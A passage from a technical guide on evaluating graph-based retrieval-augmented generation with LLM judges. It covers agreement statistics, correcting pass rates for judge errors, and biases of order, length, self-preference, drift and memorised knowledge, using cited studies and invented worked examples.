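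Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote reduces random changes in its verdicts, but a judge that misreads end dates every time will still be wrong. Using different models may help more. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) used three judges, none of which had written the answers. On 33 questions, the median of their scores matched human judgment better than any single judge's scores did.

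Neither remedy prevents drift over months. Akarsu and colleagues list a single dated version of each model, so recording the version may not be enough. It is safer to judge all systems in one session and rerun the judge on a fixed set of answers before comparing new scores with old ones.

### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can be misleading when almost all answers are faithful, as in this invented sample of 100:

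| | Judge: faithful | Judge: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: faithful** | 91 | 4 |
| **Person: unfaithful** | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 answers, but much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts it. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

```
kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)
```

The person and the judge each call 95% of the answers faithful, and they agree on 92% of the answers. If their labels were independent, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the answers, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

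Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two raters call faithful. Here it is 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91. As one category comes to dominate, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises and AC1's falls.

Researchers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some use AC1 to correct for it. In this example, though, the low kappa is a useful warning, because the judge found only one of the five unfaithful answers. A judge that labeled every answer faithful would score higher on agreement (95%) and AC1 (0.95), but its kappa would be 0.

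Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for faithful and unfaithful answers is more informative. Sensitivity is the share of faithful answers that the judge accepts, here 91/95 = 0.96. Specificity is the share of unfaithful answers that it rejects, here 1/5 = 0.20. Five unfaithful answers are too few to estimate specificity, so the labelled sample should include extra answers that are likely to be unfaithful.

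Akarsu and colleagues found both patterns. On requirements questions of three or more steps, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.04 but an AC1 of 0.57. On the Wikipedia questions, both measures were close to 0 (0.02 and 0.08), so unbalanced verdicts can't explain the low kappa. The judges disagreed, with GPT-4.1 calling 88% of the answers faithful and GPT-5.4 calling 47% faithful.

### Two small checks

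On WikiEval, Ragas agreed with people more often about faithfulness (95%) than about answer relevance (78%) or context relevance (70%), but the faithfulness pairs were easy to judge. The model wrote one answer in each pair without seeing the source page, which covered events after its training had ended. That answer had to be vague or invented, so the more faithful answer was usually obvious. Pairing two answers written from the same context, such as "Alder AG" and "Alder AG and Birch GmbH", would be a harder and more realistic test.

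WikiEval also tests only the order of the scores. If a faithful answer scores 0.3 and an unfaithful one 0.2, the pair counts as a success. So we can't tell from the 95% whether people would accept 80% of the claims in an answer that scores 0.8. Context relevance may be difficult for other methods too, since Dong and colleagues' graph-based scores matched people's ratings least well on that measure.

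Capozzi and Helbing compared 40 of GPT-5's judgments with manual labels. The Pearson correlation was 0.72, and weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70. They conclude that the scores are suitable for comparing systems but not as absolute measures.

Forty judgments are weak support even for that. If they are treated as a simple random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.84. The study compared seven systems, so each had fewer than six judgments on average, far too few to show whether GPT-5 was more lenient with one of them. If 10 of the 40 answers were wrong and GPT-5 rejected 8 of those, its true specificity could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.94.

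### Larger checks

The study by Thakur and colleagues is much larger, with about 10,900 human labels on answers from 45 submissions. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same level of support for 56% of the sentences when the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's label. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.33. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors saw the label first, but this is poor evidence that the judge is reliable, since the label may have influenced them. The two sets of assessments also covered different topics.

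GPT-4o was more generous than the assessors, who chose "no support" almost twice as often. Another person re-examined 537 disagreements without the model's help and agreed with GPT-4o on just over half and with the original assessor on about a third. The assessors had sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, while GPT-4o had sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or given partial credit because the topic was similar. One more person's opinion doesn't settle who was right, but it shows that a single person's labels are an unreliable standard, so at least two people should label each answer and discuss their disagreements.

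GPT-4o did better at ranking systems than at judging individual sentences. Kendall's τ between its rankings and people's was above 0.79. Errors on individual sentences partly cancel out when averaged, as long as they affect all systems about equally.

Agreement is higher when the judge has a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers, each paired with a reference. Three people also scored each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between two people was 0.80. For 36 of the models, the correlation with the average human score was at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual people about as well as, or better than, people agreed with one another.

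The gap between 36 and 27 arises because correlation ignores a constant bias. If a judge scores every answer 0.3 points too low, it can have a correlation of 0.95 with people and a kappa of only 0.45. A newer model isn't always a better judge. The chat version of GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.81 with people. The much older Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 0.88, although related Llama models had written some of the answers. The results from *Judge's Verdict* and the TREC study aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, models and scales differ, but they fit the expectation that comparing two answers is easier than checking a sentence against a passage.

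Comparing two models can't replace a check against people, because the models can share a mistake. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses both checks and notes that agreement between models measures robustness, not validity. In topics labelled from scratch, on sentences where GPT-4o and an assessor had disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more (kappa 0.60) than an additional person did (0.29).

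### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. The share it marks as correct, the observed pass rate, includes good answers that it accepted and bad answers that it let through:

```
observed = true · sensitivity + (1 − true) · (1 − specificity)
```

Solving for the true rate gives:

```
true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

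Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Here it is for two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.75 = 0.77 |

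System A gets a higher score from the judge, but system B scores higher after correcting for the judge's errors, because the judge accepts 40% of system A's wrong answers and only 20% of system B's. This could happen if system A's errors are harder to spot. For example, system A might add Birch GmbH to an otherwise correct answer, while system B names a city, Basel.

### The uncertainty of the correction

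Sensitivity and specificity come from a labelled sample, so they are uncertain too. Let p be the observed pass rate among n judged answers and t the corrected rate. If people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance of t is approximately:

```
           p(1−p)/n + (1−t)² · spec(1−spec)/m₀ + t² · sens(1−sens)/m₁
var(t)  =  ----------------------------------------------------------
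                              (sens + spec − 1)²
```

Suppose the judge scored 300 answers from each system, and the values in the table come from 40 answers labelled correct and 40 labelled incorrect per system. The 95% interval, t ± 1.96 · √var(t), is then 0.58 to 0.87 for system A and 0.67 to 0.87 for system B. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.05 in favour of system B has an interval from −0.13 to 0.22, so the data don't show which system is better.

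Even an unlimited number of judged answers would reduce the uncertainty in the difference only from ±0.17 to ±0.14, because most of it comes from the labels. Even then, reaching ±0.05 would take roughly 640 labelled answers per system. Lee and colleagues give a slightly adjusted interval that works better for small samples, and a way to divide the labels between correct and incorrect answers that shortens the interval.

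In tests on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, their correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals were still wide, between 0.18 and 0.27 from end to end.

### When to use only the human labels

An evaluator could also skip the judge and use only human labels. If people labelled 80 randomly chosen answers from each system, the uncertainty would be about ±0.10 for system A and ±0.09 for system B. The corrected judge gave ±0.14 and ±0.10 from the same number of labels. This comparison also understates the labelling the judge needs, because only about 27% of system A's answers are wrong, so finding 40 wrong ones would take about 150 random answers.

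Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. A judge that recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well has to be right about 88% of the time when the true pass rate is 0.75. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

A different method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

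```
estimate = human rate in sample + λ · (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)
```

Suppose people accept 75% of a random sample. The judge accepts 84% of that sample but 80% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this method more stable than the correction with sensitivity and specificity when the judge was poor. However, the method needs a representative sample of each system's answers. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set, whereas their correction tolerates such a difference.

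### Why each system needs its own labels

Labeling only one system's answers and using the resulting sensitivity and specificity for both systems can't correct their order in the example. With shared values, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Using system A's values for both gives 0.73 for system A and 0.69 for system B, so system A still wrongly ranks first, and its lead grows.

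Fiedler found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The table gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Subject and judge | Answers by Gemma 3 | Answers by Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
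| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. A comparison using one shared labelled sample ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with an interval, before relying on any correction. Systems can't share a labelled sample if their values clearly differ. Sharing may be acceptable when the values look alike, but a small sample can hide a real difference. A low J is a reason to distrust the corrected score as well as the raw one, because the formula divides by J, which magnifies any error in the other estimates.

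Human labels remain useful after the judge changes, as long as the answers and the standard stay the same. The evaluator only has to run the new judge on the labelled answers and recalculate sensitivity and specificity. A new version of the question-answering system takes more work to check, because people have to label some of its answers too.

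## Known biases of model judges and how to correct them

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong about each system's answers, but they do not remove the causes. A judge may favour the first answer it is given, the longer answer or text from its own model, and its verdicts can change between runs. An evaluator can reduce some of these biases by changing the judge's input or when it runs. Reducing bias also makes any correction for the judge's remaining errors more precise.

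### Comparing a system with itself

Zeng and colleagues ran the graph system LightRAG twice on the same questions and had GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer to each. Each set of answers should have won about half of the comparisons, but one set won 90% and the other 10%. The winning answers were longer and always came first in the prompt, and the judge compared the sets only once. Four other judges, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Gemini Flash model, produced similar results.

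Any evaluator who compares answers in pairs can repeat this test. It requires one more run of a single system and one more round of judging. If one run clearly wins, the procedure is faulty.

### The order of the answers

When Zeng and colleagues swapped the order of two LightRAG answers, the win rates changed by more than 30 points. They suggest that language models give the most weight to the beginning of a text, but they did not test this explanation.

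Han and colleagues measured the effect for an older and a newer judge. The judges compared summaries based on plain passage retrieval with summaries from the local version of Microsoft's GraphRAG. The table shows how often the graph system won:

| Source and criterion | Judge | Graph summary first | Graph summary second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97% | 12% | 54% |
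| | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Meetings, diversity | GPT-4o | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Stories, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 62% | 26% | 44% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 23% | 35% |
| Stories, diversity | GPT-4o | 63% | 55% | 59% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 56% | 44% | 50% |

In Han and colleagues' tests, the newer judge, GPT-5.4, showed a smaller order effect than the older judge for comprehensiveness but a larger one for diversity. For comprehensiveness, the gap between the two orders fell from 85 to 32 points on meetings and from 36 to 24 on stories. For diversity, it grew from 9 to 24 points on meetings and from 8 to 12 on stories. Their comparisons with the global version of Microsoft's GraphRAG follow the same pattern. Their conclusion that GPT-5.4 reduces the order effect without eliminating it therefore holds only for comprehensiveness.

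The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Han and colleagues then average the two win rates. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* instead counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times.

The second rule is more informative. In the first row of the table, the graph system won in both orders on at most 12% of the questions, and plain retrieval on at most 3%. On at least 85% of the questions, the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The judge could hardly tell the two systems apart, although the average of 54% looks like a close contest between two good systems. Counting only consistent wins would turn those 85% into ties.

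Averaging a judge's results over both answer orders does not make them correct. On the comprehensiveness of the meeting summaries, the two judges' averaged results still differ (54% against 28%). A judge that checks one answer's claims against the context avoids order bias because there is no second answer in the prompt.

### The length of the answers

Zeng and colleagues compared LightRAG answers of different lengths, averaging about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), after correcting for order. When one answer was 25 tokens longer, the win rates differed by more than 50 points, even if the main content was similar. Adding meaningless tokens could also help an answer win.

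A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more useful facts. Zeng and colleagues try to separate length from content by making the two answers equally long:

1. Both systems answer without a length limit.
2. The system with the shorter answer writes a new one, with the length of the longer answer as its target.
3. If the lengths still differ by more than 10 words after several attempts, a model adds text to the shorter answer without changing its meaning.
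4. If this fails too, the program discards the pair.

The procedure succeeds for 85% of pairs. The discarded pairs may well be those whose original lengths differed most, so the remaining ones may not be typical.

More seriously, the judge no longer scores the answer a user would get. Suppose one system answers the question about Mara Keller with "Alder AG" and another writes a paragraph. To match the paragraph's length, the first system has to add details such as Alder AG's seat in Basel, and it may invent some. It also loses the advantage of being brief. Evaluators should therefore also report the results for the original answers, along with their average lengths. If the question has a definite answer, comparing the names in the answer with the reference is better, since length then has no effect.

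### Chance and the cost of repeating

Even after correcting for order and length, Zeng and colleagues got contradictory results from repeated trials. They compared plain retrieval with FastGraphRAG, another graph system, five times on the same questions. Each system won two trials, and one was a tie.

Their full procedure uses both orders, two calls per order and 25 trials, which makes 100 judge calls per question. With 150 questions, that is 15,000 calls for each pair of systems instead of 150. The repeats average out the judge's randomness, but they do not make the 150 questions more representative.

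Setting the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always chooses the most probable next token, is a cheaper way to reduce variation. It does not remove all variation, because commercial model services can still return different outputs for the same input. It can also hide uncertainty, because a judge that is almost undecided between two answers will pick the same one each time and may look confident.

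LightRAG's developers had reported a 66.7% win rate over plain retrieval on a collection of agricultural textbooks, but under the new procedure the rate was 39.1%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new procedure allows ties, which made up more than 20% of the results in most comparisons. If a fifth of the results on this collection were ties, LightRAG would have won 49% of the rest (39.1 / 80). That would erase its advantage but not make it clearly worse than plain retrieval.

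Zeng and colleagues also used different questions, replaced the diversity criterion with relevance, and had the judge give scores instead of choosing a winner. The length alignment changed some of the answers themselves. The fall therefore does not show how much of LightRAG's original lead came from bias.

### Verdicts that change over time

For the repeated faithfulness judgments by Akarsu and colleagues, the table gives Cohen's kappa between the first and second verdicts on the same questions and systems:

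| What changed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same day) | 0.76 | – |
| Eleven weeks passed, identical inputs | 0.14 | −0.05 and 0.00 |
| The embedding model used for retrieval | 0.14 | 0.48 |

GPT-4.1 has two values in the second row because Akarsu and colleagues repeated its judgments for both embedding models.

The first 0.14 must have come from the judge or the service that runs it, because the inputs were identical. The second combines the judge's own instability with verdict changes that should occur when the inputs change. Changing the embedding model also changed the contexts and answers in 94% of cases, and a new answer may be faithful where the old one was not.

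GPT-4.1 was the more stable judge when the embedding model changed but the less stable one over time, so a judge that passes one of these stability tests may still fail the other.

Both judges also became more lenient over the eleven weeks. The share of answers they accepted rose by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 41 for GPT-4.1. A developer who compares a new system's scores with earlier ones could mistake this drift for a large improvement in the system.

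When an evaluator reruns the judge on a fixed set of answers to detect drift, some verdicts will change even if the judge hasn't drifted. GPT-5.4 changed 12% of its verdicts when rerun on the same day, and at that rate between 8% and 16% of 300 verdicts would change by chance. If clearly more change, the evaluator has to judge the old systems again, and can do so only if their contexts and answers were stored along with their scores.

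Evaluators can also run an open-weight judge on their own hardware, so that nobody else can change the model. Naiff, Alves and Pinto (2026), in *Beyond Vector Search*, ran seven such judges on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. They estimate that the whole process, including loading the documents, took about seven hours. But a model small enough for such a computer may judge less well than the best commercial ones.

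### Whether faithfulness falls with longer chains

The instability affects one of the main findings of Akarsu and colleagues, that the graph system's answers became less faithful when a question required more steps. These are the shares of its answers that each judge rated faithful:

| Questions | Judge | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, first embedding model | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
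| | GPT-4.1 | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| Requirements, second embedding model | GPT-5.4 | 52% | 55% | 40% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 86% | 20% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-5.4 | 42% | 54% | 58% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 94% | 88% | 80% |

With the second embedding model, GPT-4.1's ratings on the requirements fell steeply, while GPT-5.4's showed no clear trend. Eleven weeks later, Akarsu and colleagues had both models judge a new batch of answers, and the pattern reversed. GPT-5.4's ratings fell from 71% to 20% with the first embedding model and from 79% to 0% with the second, while GPT-4.1 accepted 93–95% of the answers across all systems and showed no trend. A researcher who used only GPT-4.1 would have reported a steep fall in the first round and none in the second.

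Some fall on the requirements is probably real, because each judge found it at some point and it appeared again both in a new batch of answers and when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. Its size is less certain. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the fall ranged from 12 to 79 points. Each percentage for the requirements is also based on only about 20 answers, so a rate of 40% has a 95% interval from roughly 22% to 61%.

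The scoring method may have contributed, because each answer received a single verdict and one unsupported claim could make the whole answer unfaithful. Suppose the context supports each claim with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims is then fully faithful 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims only 46% of the time. If questions with more steps led to longer answers, the rate would fall even if each claim was just as likely to be supported. Scoring each claim separately would show whether this happened.

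On the Wikipedia questions, the two judges disagree on the direction of the trend. Overall, one judge accepted 88% of the answers and the other accepted 47% of the same answers. They gave the same verdict on 48%, which is the agreement expected if each had assigned its verdicts at random in those proportions. Only human labels could show which judge was more accurate.

### Preference for a model's own answers

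A judge may favour answers written by the same model or by another in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that connects this preference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. The judge may rate an answer higher because its wording is familiar.

Measuring the preference is difficult because a model's own answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand for their true quality. That solves only part of the problem, since a judge that is lenient with everyone would show the same difference. The evaluator also has to subtract the judge's leniency towards other models:

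```
leniency(judge, model) = judge's pass rate − people's pass rate
self-preference        = leniency(judge, own model) − leniency(judge, other models)
```

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of its own model's answers and people accept 75%. The judge accepts 70% of another model's answers and people accept 65%. The judge is 10 points too lenient with its own model and 5 points too lenient with the other, so its self-preference is 5 points. The 15-point gap between the judge's two pass rates overstates its self-preference, because people also accept more of its own model's answers.

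*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures self-preference using ranks instead of human labels. For each answer, it subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other judges. If the other judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it second, the difference is 1. General leniency doesn't affect the result because every judge has the same ranks to assign. The method requires several judges to rank every answer, and it can't detect a preference that all of them share.

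In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether judges overlook errors in their own model's answers in RAG over text. For each of 275 questions, they changed one fact in the source passages. In one case, a 48% increase in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% increase. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and all three then checked every answer against the original passages.

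On average, a model caught the planted errors in its own answers only 0.5 points less often than the other two models did, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. Gemini caught errors in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught errors in theirs almost 4 points less often. Gemini was the strictest judge of every model's answers, so its result is not evidence that it judges its own answers more harshly. Averaging over the three models cancels such differences in strictness.

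Judges also have to be tested on identical answers. In this study, all three judges did worst on Grok's answers, which included far more refusals than GPT's. Comparing each judge's accuracy on its own answers with its accuracy on other models' answers would have mixed the judge's bias with the difficulty of the answers.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* presents TGComplete, a system that fills in a knowledge graph's missing relationships by searching Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-7B checks whether the text supports each new relationship before the system adds it. When the same model later judged the added relationships, it was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3. It was not more lenient than DeepSeek-V3 towards relationships added by a rival system, GoG, which generates them from memory.

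The study describes this as bias towards a model's own output. However, GoG also used Qwen2.5-7B, so this bias should have appeared there too. Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B had already approved TGComplete's relationships. Under the default settings, a relationship that the model judged unsupported could not pass, so the judge was largely repeating its own earlier check. Most of GoG's relationships also had no supporting passage, which left the judge little room for leniency. Whichever explanation is right, the judge should be a different model from any used in the system, including those that filter its evidence.

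Self-preference seems small when the judge can check answers against facts. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little or none when models compared short answers with a reference, although it counted a case only if a model accepted its own answer and the other judges rejected it. The risk is greater in open-ended scoring. *Who Judges Matters* cites studies in which judges favored answers from their own model family, even after adjusting for quality or when the judges followed a detailed scoring guide.

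Model judges may also share a preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between texts, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing beyond this shared one. Using a judge from another company would not correct the shared preference, which could favour a system that has a model write a paragraph over one that returns "Alder AG" straight from the database.

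The usual correction for self-preference is to choose a judge from a different model family. This may require sending private data to a second company or accepting a weaker judge. If the compared systems use the same answering model, self-preference should affect them about equally. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* relies on this, since GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all its answers. It also uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a check on a sample of 50 questions.

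### One model in several roles

A model that both writes the reference answers and judges other answers against them can repeat its own misreading, as GPT-5 could in the Swiss registry study. The risk grows if the same model also writes the answers being judged, even if it doesn't prefer its own style.

In a study by Akarsu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote the requirements, answered questions about them and judged the answers. To test part of this overlap, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite 332 answers from the same retrieved contexts, and the ranking of the systems did not change. But the test removed only one of the overlaps, because GPT-5.4 had still written the requirements and both judges came from OpenAI.

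Using a different model for each role makes a shared misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out. A reference answer from a checked query is safer, but it takes some human time for each type of question.

### Judging from memory

A model judge should grade against the reference answer even when the reference conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this on four public question sets. They replaced each reference with a wrong answer, then had 13 judges grade two answers, one matching the replacement and one matching the original. Under the new reference, judges should mark only the answer matching the replacement as correct.

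Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as the name of an unrelated person. Others were plausible alternatives that GPT-5 had written. The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the judges lost on science questions:

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
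| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Most of this loss in accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The likely cause is the judges' memorized knowledge, since the loss nearly disappeared when the replacement matched it. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that more capable judges do not solve the problem. Their results support this for larger models of the same kind, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any question set. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, after finding that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when grading. But its evidence about the newer GPT-5.2 comes from other tasks, so the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge deserves more weight.

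Better prompts only partly helped GPT-4o. A stronger instruction reduced its loss on random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised that loss to 66.2, although it reduced the loss on plausible replacements from 22.0 to 17.8.

The risk that a model judge grades from memory instead of the reference answer is probably small for a private graph, because the judge has little to remember. It is larger for a public company register, especially in tests that edit the graph. Suppose an evaluator changes Keller's directorship from Alder AG to Cedar SA, and the system correctly answers "Cedar SA". A judge that remembers Alder AG may reject the answer, and the system will seem to have ignored the edit. A program that compares company names avoids this and costs almost nothing to run. If the answers are too varied for a program, the evaluator can first test the judge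 on some swapped reference answers. This test needs no human labels because the right verdicts are known in advance.

Memory can also make a judge look better than it is. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, the judges caught 78–91% of the planted errors. Those errors concerned public events, so the judges may have recognised some of them without using the passages. The judges could miss more errors about a private company.

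### What several judges can and cannot show

If a result depends on one judge's peculiarities, it may disappear under another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSU*, therefore kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Their system, HyperSU, uses a hypergraph, in which one connection can join more than two entities. These are its average accuracy scores and those of five other systems on the benchmark from *When to use Graphs in RAG*:

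| System | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSU | 68.7 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Hyper-RAG | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 62.6 | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 54.4 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| LightRAG | 54.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 |

HyperSU leads by at least 5.5 points under every judge, which is good evidence that its first place does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. HyperGraphRAG scores slightly higher than Hyper-RAG under Gemini 2.5 Pro, so second place varies with the judge. The judges compared answers with references here, so their agreement is weak evidence of how stable faithfulness scores would be.

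Liu, Chen and colleagues also used measures that need no judge, which a judge's biases can't affect. On each of three other question sets, HyperSU retrieved the largest share of the needed passages. It had the highest word-level F1 on two of them and came second to HyperGraphRAG on the third (72.9 against 73.2).

Naiff and colleagues compared two systems that answer questions about climate research in the Amazon. The first retrieved text passages, and the second added community summaries from a Neo4j graph. The second system retrieved more of the needed information, according to all seven judges' scores. Almost all the judges scored its context relevance at 0.60–0.70, compared with 0.20–0.35 for the first system.

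The judges agreed less about faithfulness. Most judges' scores fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while one judge's scores for the second system ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. The study used only 22 questions, and no experts checked the verdicts. The second system also had a new embedding model, a new reranker and five retrieved texts instead of two, so the judges' agreement does not show that the graph caused the improvement.

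Agreement among judges also doesn't rule out a bias they all share. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, five models from different companies agreed that LightRAG was much better than itself. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of the answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, even though it costs three times as much as using one judge.

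An evaluator who uses several judges should publish each one's scores separately, since an average would hide a gap as wide as 88% versus 47%. Having humans label only the answers on which the judges disagree saves time but misses any error that all the judges share, so the labelled sample should also include answers on which they all agree.

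## Comparing systems and locating the fault

A combination of scores often shows which step caused a wrong answer, though no single score does. The same scores can show which of two systems is better if the systems differ only in the part under test and are compared on enough questions.

### Reading the scores together

Low evidence recall with high faithfulness suggests that the retriever failed. The model kept to its context, but the context lacked the facts. High recall with low faithfulness suggests that the answering model failed. If both are high and the answer is still wrong, the cause is probably the serialisation, the graph or the reference answer. Other faults can produce the same scores, so each diagnosis needs a check:

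| Scores | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low evidence recall, high faithfulness | Retriever | Put the needed relationships into the context by hand. The answer should become correct. |
| High evidence recall, low faithfulness | Answering model | Have a person confirm the unsupported claims, then try another model or prompt on the same context. |
| High faithfulness to the text, lower faithfulness to the retrieved subgraph | Serialisation | Restore the lost date or direction in the text and run the model again. |
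| Correct by the graph, wrong by the sources | Graph | Compare the stored facts with the source documents. |
| High recall and faithfulness, wrong even by the graph | Reference answer or scoring rule | Rerun the reference query and have a person compare the result with the answer. |
| Low recall or faithfulness, correct answer | Perhaps none, but the model may have answered from memory | Edit the deciding relationship and see whether the answer changes. |
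| High faithfulness, low answer relevance | Refusals or vague answers | Count the refusals separately and read the other answers. |

These patterns apply to single questions, and averages can hide them. If the retriever fails on half the questions and the model misreads the context on the other half, average recall and average faithfulness both look mediocre. It is better to assign a pattern to each wrong answer and count how often each pattern occurs.

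In one failure from the example, the program dropped the dates from the text and the model answered "Alder AG and Birch GmbH". In another, the text was complete and the model answered "Alder AG".

| | "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" | "Alder AG" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence recall within the graph | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness to the text | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness to the retrieved subgraph | 0.75 | 1 |
| Set F1, reference from the graph ("Alder AG") | 0.67 | 1 |
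| Score, reference from the sources ("none") | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two faithfulness scores for "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" suggests a serialisation fault. To confirm it, the evaluator restores "until 2023" in the text and runs the model again. If the answer still includes Birch GmbH, the model is also at fault.

If the model now answers "Alder AG", the first failure has turned into the second, which the evaluator can detect only by checking the answer against the reference from the sources. The evaluator then searches the official gazette for a notice of Keller's departure in 2024. If there is one, the import missed it, and if there is none, no change to the system would have produced the right answer.

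A result from *When to use Graphs in RAG* shows why the checks matter. On reasoning questions about novels, the graph system HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the evidence, while its successor, HippoRAG2, retrieved only 70%. Yet HippoRAG's answers were less accurate (39% against 53%). The model may have made poor use of HippoRAG's contexts, which were about seven times as long as HippoRAG2's. But HippoRAG's ROUGE-L was also much lower (11% against 33%), which suggests that its answers were longer, and the accuracy score penalizes true statements that are missing from the reference. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

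### Keeping the comparison fair

A comparison of two retrievers should use the same questions, answering model, context budget and judge for both. Han and colleagues saved what each system retrieved, then used a single script to generate all the answers so that only retrieval differed.

Even so, their context budgets were unequal. Plain retrieval passed on ten text passages, and the local version of Microsoft's GraphRAG passed on ten entities. But each entity came with descriptions, relationships and community summaries, so on the news questions of MultiHop-RAG the graph system's contexts averaged 9,770 tokens and those of plain retrieval 3,631. In a further test, Han and colleagues gave plain retrieval enough extra passages to match. These are the percentages of correct responses with Llama-3.1-70B:

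| System | Inference | Comparison | Time | No answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, ten passages | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
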